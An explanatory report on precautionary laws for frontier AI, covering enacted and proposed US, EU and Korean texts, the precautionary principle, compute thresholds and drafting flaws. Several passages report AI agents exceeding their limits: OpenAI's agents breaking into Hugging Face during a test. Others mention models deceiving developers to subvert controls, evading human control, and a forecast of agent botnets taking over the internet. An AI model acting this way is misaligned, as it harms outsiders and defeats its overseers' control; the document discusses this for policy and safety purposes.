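# Precautionary legal provisions for frontier AI and artificial general intelligence: what they can require and how they have been drafted

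## What are precautionary laws for frontier AI, and which exist?

Precautionary laws for frontier AI place duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models, and give powers to governments, before a model has caused serious harm or been shown likely to. Some duties are light, such as publishing a safety plan. Others would require a company to get a government's permission before releasing a model, and one bill in the United States Congress would outlaw a class of systems entirely. By December 2026 the European Union, South Korea and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) had enacted precautionary laws. Congress had not, though members introduced several bills in the second half of the year.

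### Frontier models and the vocabulary of the laws

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest current capability. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many jobs it was not specifically built for, such as writing software, summarizing a contract or operating a computer. Statutes often call such a system a foundation model. Developers train a model by having a computer process vast quantities of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs improve. The weights are stored as a very large computer file. Theft of the weights is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because anyone who has a copy and the hardware to run it can use the model outside the developer's control or train its safeguards away.

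Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It appeals to legislators because a company can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists. Most American texts set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for that figure in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

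Deployment means making a model available to people outside the company, through an app or an interface that other firms' software can call. Internal use is the developer's own use of the model, including before release. A law that applies only from the day of release does not cover internal use before then. Internal use can do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, during an OpenAI test.

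Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes both as theoretical. Neither term has an agreed legal or technical definition, and drafters do not always distinguish them. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their first summary of their bill against superintelligence, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, though by most accounts a system that only matches human performance would be AGI.

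### Rules before harm, liability after it

The law has long dealt with dangerous products through liability. An injured person sues, and a court decides whether the maker was at fault and whether that fault caused the injury. The prospect of paying damages gives makers a reason to be careful in advance, but a claim still requires an injury. Congress is also considering AI bills of this type. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, both of which would create rights to sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking.

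A developer breaks a precautionary provision by failing to publish, test, report or stop, and it makes no difference whether anybody came to harm.

Some drafts mix the two approaches. Senators negotiating a bill in September 2026 considered imposing a duty of care, the standard courts apply in negligence cases after an accident. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This power would have let the secretary examine a company's care without waiting for an accident.

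Precautionary laws for frontier AI address large-scale harm. California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, concerns the risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Discrimination, surveillance and misuse of personal data mostly fall under other statutes, which Maldonado notes regulate how people use a system rather than how a developer builds it.

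### Types of provision, from disclosure to bans

Disclosure rules are the least intrusive, because a company chooses its own precautions but has to describe them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. According to Counsel Stack's text of the duty, the framework must cover, among other things, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it. Large developers also send confidential summaries of internal-use risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the digest at the head of California Legislature's *SB 53*.

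Testing rules go further because they prescribe an activity. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2023, was milder, requiring companies to give the government the results of such tests.

In an audit, an outsider examines the company's work. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would require two kinds. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, large developers would undergo a yearly audit of their compliance. The very largest would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government, to assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The IVO assessment is the stronger check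 because a compliance auditor could give a clean report to a company that faithfully follows a poor plan.

Incident reporting requires little of a company until something goes wrong, but it can still serve as a precaution. Many reportable incidents are smaller than the catastrophe the law aims to prevent, such as the theft of model weights or a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. Reports of these incidents give officials a warning they would otherwise lack.

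Under a prior approval rule, a company may not proceed until an official agrees, so the developer bears the burden of showing that its model is safe enough. Roll Call reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would require firms to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. None of the enacted laws in the table below requires prior approval for frontier models. The current administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

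A stop order halts work that a developer was free to begin without permission. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use on a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a comparable power to the secretary of homeland security. It would also require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, which they would need to carry out a stop order (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

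Developers can comply with a ban only by not building or releasing the system. The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The maximum penalty would be 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

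This ranking is rough, because an IVO that can access a company's records at any time may burden the company more than a narrowly worded stop-order power that officials never use.

### The main texts and their status

President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 soon after he returned to office in January 2025. SB 1047, a much stricter California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required outside audits and a means of shutting a model down, and would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting in part that it singled out models by their cost and size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

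Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which focused on disclosure. Legislators also narrowed this bill to address opponents' concerns, removing provisions that included a requirement for independent audits from 2030 (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Newsom signed the amended version. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 replaced its definition of a frontier model with California's. According to Maldonado, Illinois's SB 315 also matches that definition.

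The federal bills date from the summer and autumn of 2026. Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in the Senate on September 23 and in the House a day later.

| Text | Jurisdiction | Date | Status in December 2026 | Types of provision |
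|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | United States | October 2023 | Not in force; Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Disclosure to government, including test results |
| SB 1047 | California | 2024 | Never law; Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Disclosure, testing, audit, incident reporting, shutdown capability, ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk |
| EU AI Act | European Union | 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Disclosure to the regulator, testing, incident reporting, power to restrict or recall a model |
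| Code of Practice under the EU AI Act | European Union | July 2025 | In use; voluntary | Safety framework, testing, outside evaluation, incident reporting |
| AI Basic Act | South Korea | Passed December 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Risk assessment and mitigation, incident monitoring, disclosure to government |
| SB 53 | California | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure, incident reporting |
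| RAISE Act | New York | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Disclosure, incident reporting |
| SB 315 | Illinois | 2026 | Enacted | Frontier-safety duties closely related to those of SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States | July 2026 | Bill in committee; a sponsor is redrafting it | Disclosure, audit, incident reporting, stop orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | United States | July 2026 | Bill; not passed | Shutdown capability, incident reporting, stop orders |
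| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538, S. 5493) | United States | September 2026 | Bill in committee in both chambers | Prior approval, pause, ban |

A developer can show that it meets the EU act's duties by following the Code of Practice, which is not law. A developer that declines to sign the code must show this by other means. South Korea's act leaves the compute threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the American state laws.

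The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to require testing.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is also missing from the table because it is voluntary. Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes its contents as largely voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. An executive order of June 2026 also sets up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes.

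### Congress since the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that the old Congress has not passed lapses when the new one convenes in January 2027, so the sponsors of all three federal bills in the table will probably have to reintroduce them. They will also need Republican votes. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats hold, and if Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber.

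The outgoing Congress has focused on chip exports and energy permits for data centers. The Associated Press reported on December 4 that several bills and discussion drafts on frontier safety were circulating, with no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final text.

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, worked with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, to revise an AI bill that Thune and Klobuchar had first introduced in 2023 (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). The revised text included the duty of care. It would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that any markup (the committee session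 at which members amend a bill and vote on it) would have to wait until the weeks after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In late November he spoke of common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). The three senators do not appear to have introduced their revised text.

Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors in the House, is reworking the bill and may advance it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would leave stricter state laws in force, Lau and colleagues write, citing Politico. Developers would also face new rules on disclosing and auditing recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI does most of the work of creating its own successors. More than two dozen members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety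 and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills. Wiener will also sit in the new House. Crowell & Moring list independently verified safety standards among his aims, similar to a requirement removed from his California bill in 2025.

On November 30, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for legislation. It includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and independent testing backed by a government power to block unsafe models. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for them. In remarks collected by the progressive news site Common Dreams, he pointed out that the company had so far supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October 2026, would let the government block a model only if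 it poses imminent catastrophic harm.

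## Why legislate before harm has been shown?

A law that applies before any accident imposes burdens now to prevent a harm that may never occur. Environmental lawyers have long debated when this is justified, mostly in terms of the precautionary principle. The principle has several versions that support very different laws, so people can agree that AI calls for precaution and still disagree about most of what a bill should contain.

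### Versions of the precautionary principle

Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992, states a weak version of the precautionary principle. When there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, it bars governments from citing a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it does not tell a government what to do, and the word "cost-effective" leaves room to reject a measure as too expensive. Even critics of the principle, such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), accept that the weakest versions are sensible.

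A stricter version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity. They have to show that it is safe, rather than the regulator having to show that it is dangerous. A meeting of environmentalists issued the Wingspread Declaration in 1998, which took this position and dropped the Rio Declaration's condition that the damage be serious or irreversible.

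The strong version of the precautionary principle prohibits an activity until it has been shown to be safe. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes a formula under which activities "should not proceed" when their potential adverse effects are not fully understood.

The weak version of the precautionary principle is enough to justify most of the American provisions already enacted. California can require a developer to publish a safety framework and report incidents without proof that its models are dangerous, because these duties are fairly light and produce information. The stop orders in the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, also fit the weak version, because the government would still have to justify each order.

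Licensing needs the burden-shifting version of the precautionary principle. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced around the start of December 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill rests on the strong version. Their permanent ban on superintelligence goes further, because developers presumably could not get it lifted by producing evidence of safety.

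### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) borrows the idea of an option from finance, where a buyer pays a small sum now for the right to make a decision later. He argues that when regulators face an irreversible harm and do not know how large or how likely it is, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

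To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that releasing a model brings $10 billion in benefits if it is safe and $100 billion in damage if it is not, and that it has an 8 percent chance of being unsafe. Immediate release has an expected value of $1.2 billion (92 percent of 10, minus 8 percent of 100), so a regulator who looked only at the average outcome would allow it. Now suppose six months of testing would reveal for certain whether the model is safe, but would cost $2 billion in delayed benefits. The developer would then release the model only if it was safe, and the expected value would rise to $7.2 billion (92 percent of 10, minus 2).

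This result depends on the harm being irreversible and on the tests being informative. If the developer could withdraw a bad model after only $5 billion of damage, immediate release would be worth $8.8 billion, and the tests would not justify the delay. If the tests were uninformative, waiting would waste $2 billion.

Harm from AI is hardest to reverse once a model's weights leave the developer's control. A company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The argument from option value is therefore stronger for rules about securing or publishing weights than for rules about an ordinary chatbot.

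Sunstein has since pointed out that "irreversible" is ambiguous, because time runs one way and every loss is therefore irreversible in a sense. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) separates the loss of flexibility from the loss of something unique. Copying a model's weights causes a loss of flexibility. Mass deaths are a loss of something unique, and the calculations above capture them poorly because they treat every harm as an amount of money.

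### Risks on every side

Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, objects mainly to the stronger versions of the precautionary principle. He argues that they are incoherent because there are risks on all sides, including those that precautions create. A regulator who blocks a model may also block a medicine it would have helped to discover, or leave software flaws for attackers to find first. Taken literally, the strong version would forbid both releasing the model and blocking it.

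The Center for Progressive Reform, in *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, replied that the risks are often far from equal. It gives the example of offshore oil, where saving energy would avoid the need for many wells, so the choice is between a possible catastrophe and no appreciable risk. Some AI provisions are similar. It is hard to see how making a company publish its safety plan could lead to disaster. But a long pause would postpone benefits that might include saving lives. Amodei, who wants to slow AI down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

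In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) proposes a narrower rule of the same name, under which governments take special precautions against worst-case outcomes without waiting for proof. He gives three grounds for it. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of very large losses. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths amounts to a thousand deaths on average, yet it is easy to ignore because it will probably not happen. Second, politicians are prone to delay when a precaution costs money today and its benefits arrive much later. Third, people can estimate the probabilities under risk but not under uncertainty, so an agency that counts only what it can quantify will in effect treat an uncertain catastrophe as impossible.

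American frontier laws follow a similar logic by covering only catastrophic risk, although an accident that kills 50 people is much smaller than the worst outcomes people fear from AI. The narrower principle does not settle the argument, because opponents of regulation also claim to be preventing a catastrophe, namely China overtaking the United States. Someone who fears both outcomes still has to estimate how likely each is and how much a given law would change those odds.

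### The SB 1047 veto and the California Report

Newsom accepted the weak version of the precautionary principle even though he vetoed SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might be warranted if Congress did nothing.

He thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, and that it did not draw on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI could do and where it was heading.

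These objections are hard to reconcile, because if small models are dangerous, the law should cover more models, whereas the point about basic functions is a reason to regulate less. Newsom wanted the law to consider whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, but a law based on that criterion would probably have missed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began in a developer's own test. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, called the veto a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats might "materialize quickly".

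There was little direct evidence of catastrophic risk at the time. Even in May 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment, though potentially catastrophic (*Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models*, 2025).

Newsom had meanwhile asked three prominent academics to lead a study, which was published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill, but argued that policymakers should accept evidence from simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons, as well as from harm that has already happened. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

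Bommasani and colleagues cite historical cases that include tobacco and oil. Cigarette companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while publicly stressing doubt about them. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, but the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should draw on an industry's expertise but have outsiders verify its claims, an approach they call "trust but verify".

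They use the internet as an example of the harm delay can cause. Researchers were writing about insecure operating systems in the 1970s, when the network was still a small government project. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine and compromised 5 to 10 percent of all computers on the internet within a day. Policymakers responded to individual incidents but did not change the underlying design. By the time the internet became commercial, its security flaws were very hard to remove.

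The warnings in all of these cases turned out to be right, which weakens them as evidence for acting early. A study of technologies that alarmed experts and then proved harmless might support the opposite conclusion. The tobacco and oil cases support disclosure more strongly than restrictions, because the public would have benefited from seeing the companies' research even if the fears had been exaggerated. Bommasani and colleagues also caution that AI companies may not share the motives of the tobacco and oil companies. They advise legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines.

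The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (Bommasani et al., 2025) also discusses the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared, especially if capabilities jump suddenly. The California report recommends rules that generate evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reporting. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after the California report was published, took much the same approach. Such rules impose little burden and keep stricter action possible, but they help only if the warning comes well before the harm and the government has some power to act on it.

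### Slowing down, and the case against it

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the case for delay has become stronger since 2023, when a prominent open letter called for a pause. He writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little use for the extra time. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting models to behave as intended) would greatly reduce the danger.

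He changed his mind about the pace of development because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He concedes that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack is good evidence that agents can harm outsiders in ways nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence for the botnet forecast, which assumes that capabilities will grow quickly while behavior fails to improve. The forecast can be checked between March and September 2027.

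Amodei believes voluntary restraint is not enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable" and maintains that the right choices can make the risks very small.

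Some people who are more worried than Amodei reject that last premise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts it without argument. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that scientists can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be. In an essay that Common Dreams summarized, they warn that approving models one by one could let companies continue dangerous work with official approval. If they are right about the tests, delay without better science would achieve much less than Amodei hopes, and the case for a ban becomes stronger.

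Trump rejects the premise that new law is needed. In September he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", as WLRN reported, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. CBS News, in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), noted that it was unclear which rules he meant. Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

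Some people who are not Republicans share that suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was leading that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's position does not show that Amodei is wrong about the risks, but it is a reason for someone outside the industry to check his claims and write the rules.

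The administration has been less hostile to oversight in practice than Trump's posts suggest. A White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Part of the disagreement is over whether precautions should depend on the president's discretion or on a statute that would also bind his successors.

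Competition with China is the most common argument against acting early. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China" (TheWrap, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). The larger its lead, the more delay the United States can accept for the sake of caution, but estimates of that lead differ. Trump said the country was ahead "by a lot" in a post quoted in Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*. Amodei puts the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his November essay.

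The extra year or two Amodei hopes for is longer than the lead he describes, so the United States could not take it alone without falling behind. He therefore also wants tight controls on chip exports and an attempt to coordinate with China. Competition with China is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one against audits or incident reports, which need not delay development for long.

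Johnson has also said that AI legislation cannot be rushed. But because legislation is slow, there is reason to begin before the evidence is complete. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from the same week as the MONITOR Act, would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt models, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in April 2027, those measures would not apply until October 2028.

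## Which models and companies do the laws cover?

American frontier AI laws usually identify the most powerful models first, mostly by training compute, and then place the heavier duties only on large companies. The cut-off figures, or coverage thresholds, differ enough between laws that the EU's rules can cover a model that California's do not. Under one federal bill, a model's status would depend on the price of renting chips.

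### Tests for models

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) compares several early definitions, including two from Executive Order 14110. The order's main definition was based on what a model could do. It covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that were very good at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, or if it was not yet dangerous but could easily be made so.

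Applying that definition would mean testing a model and then arguing about the results. The order therefore included an interim definition, to be used until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³. The lower threshold partly addressed the objection Newsom later raised against SB 1047, that small, specialized models can be dangerous too. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no similar threshold and cover only general-purpose models, so a model that only designs proteins would be exempt however much compute was used to train it.

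The version of SB 1047 that California's senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if either its training took more than 10²⁶ operations or it used enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The final version covered a model if its training both took more than 10²⁶ operations and used compute that cost more than $100 million.

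Joining the conditions in a definition with "or" covers more models than joining them with "and", because a model has to meet only one condition instead of all of them. The May text would have covered a highly capable model trained cheaply by a more efficient method, but the final text would not. In 2024 the cost condition made no practical difference, Bullock and colleagues note, because 10²⁶ operations cost more than $100 million anyway. Once compute became cheap enough, the final text would also have excluded models with very large training runs.

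Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the European Commission can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission weighs seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the number of users. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. A model can therefore be covered without crossing the EU's compute threshold, whereas most American definitions cover only models that cross a threshold.

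The EU's figure is also a tenth of the American one. Caputo (2025) writes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and similar models already qualify. He expects the compute figure to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Commission's AI Office has few staff and needs a simple way to decide which models to look at.

As passed in 2025, New York's RAISE Act covered a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost over $100 million in compute, or a model distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which can transfer much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The March 2026 amendments replaced this definition with California's. That removed the distillation clause, which was the only provision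 in these laws aimed directly at a well-known way around a compute threshold.

California's definition counts the operations used in the original training run together with those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Counsel Stack. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the threshold by stopping the original run just short of 10²⁶ operations and then continuing to train the model under another name.

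The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) bases its threshold on the cost of compute instead of the number of operations. Under the sponsor's draft of July 13, a system qualifies if the compute used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. "Develop" is broader than "train" and could include experiments and failed runs that never became part of the finished system.

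### Tests for companies

In California, a company that trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer", with stricter duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any business counts, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would be a large developer. Investment does not count as revenue, so a laboratory that had just raised billions might not be.

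The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Anyone who has trained a model above the compute threshold, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For very large frontier developers, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Spending includes security and evaluation as well as training, so a company cannot stay in a lower tier by classifying its costs as safety work. The 36-month period also makes it harder to stay in a lower tier by moving income or expenses from one year to the next.

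The AI Kill Switch Act covers a company only if it earns at least $500 million a year from the covered technology itself and offers that technology to others through a hosted service, a software interface or something similar. The bill does not cover a system used only inside the company. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July attack on Hugging Face involved a model OpenAI had not released.

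Another weakness of the revenue test is that it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a particular model, one released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so its operator would have no duties for that model until January 2028. By then, a successor would probably have surpassed it. Reading "technology" as a company's whole line of models would solve this, but the draft does not specify that meaning.

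| Text | Test for models | Test for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Dangerous capabilities; for reporting, more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ on mainly biological data | None |
| SB 1047, May 2024 version | More than 10²⁶ operations, or equivalent expected performance | None |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute; some fine-tuned models | None |
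| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or Commission decision | None |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | Stricter duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Stricter duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | Stricter duties at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, and again at $5 billion and $10 billion, over 36 months |
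| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million in compute at cloud prices | At least $500 million in yearly revenue from the technology |

Other states have drafted bills with thresholds similar to California's. Utah's HB 286 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill failed in the state senate after the White House opposed it. Uniform thresholds spare companies from checking their status state by state, but they also spread any mistake in California's figures to other states.

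### Drafting errors in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's coverage clause has faulty cross-references that need fixing before anyone can rely on it. Its definitions are numbered (1) to (22), but other clauses refer to them by letter. The definition of a frontier developer, for instance, cites "subsection (l)" of a section that has no subsection (l). The letters match the numbers by position, since l is the twelfth letter of the alphabet and definition (12) is "frontier model". The drafters presumably switched from letters to numbers without updating the references. A court would probably supply the intended meaning, but the same faulty references appear in the clause that lets an official change the thresholds, where a challenger would have the most reason to exploit them.

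The threshold appears as "10✖26" when copied from the sponsors' July 22 PDF, perhaps only because the file does not preserve a superscript. Read as multiplication, this would be 260 operations, which every foundation model would exceed. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan writes 10²⁶ in its summary, so the sponsors almost certainly meant that figure.

The definition of an affiliate could cause more trouble. SB 53 counts companies under common control "directly or indirectly", but the FRONTIER Act mentions only control "through an intermediary". Taken literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. The parent could then keep the revenue while the subsidiary did the research, and neither would meet both halves of the test for a large developer. A judge might read the clause more broadly, but Congress could avoid the question by copying SB 53's wording.

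Trahan released a summary of her rewritten bill on November 19. She had not published the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The next version may not have these problems.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion active parameters (those used to process any given piece of text) on 40 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. About two of these run the text through the model, and four work out how to adjust the parameter.

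6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The model's training compute is nearly ten times the EU's threshold and 4 percent below the American one. The company now adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. If this takes another 10²⁵ operations, the total will be 1.06 × 10²⁶. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all count later training, so all three would cover the model. The stopgap definition in Executive Order 14110 and the final text of SB 1047 had no such rule in the definition itself, so lawyers could have argued over whether reinforcement learning was part of the original model's training.

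The amount of reinforcement learning in this example is modest. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites estimates that training after the initial run took 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute, and many observers expected that share to grow.

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total requires 2.65 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 73.6 million chip-hours. A cluster of 50,000 chips would take two months. At $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost about $147 million, which puts the model over the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act.

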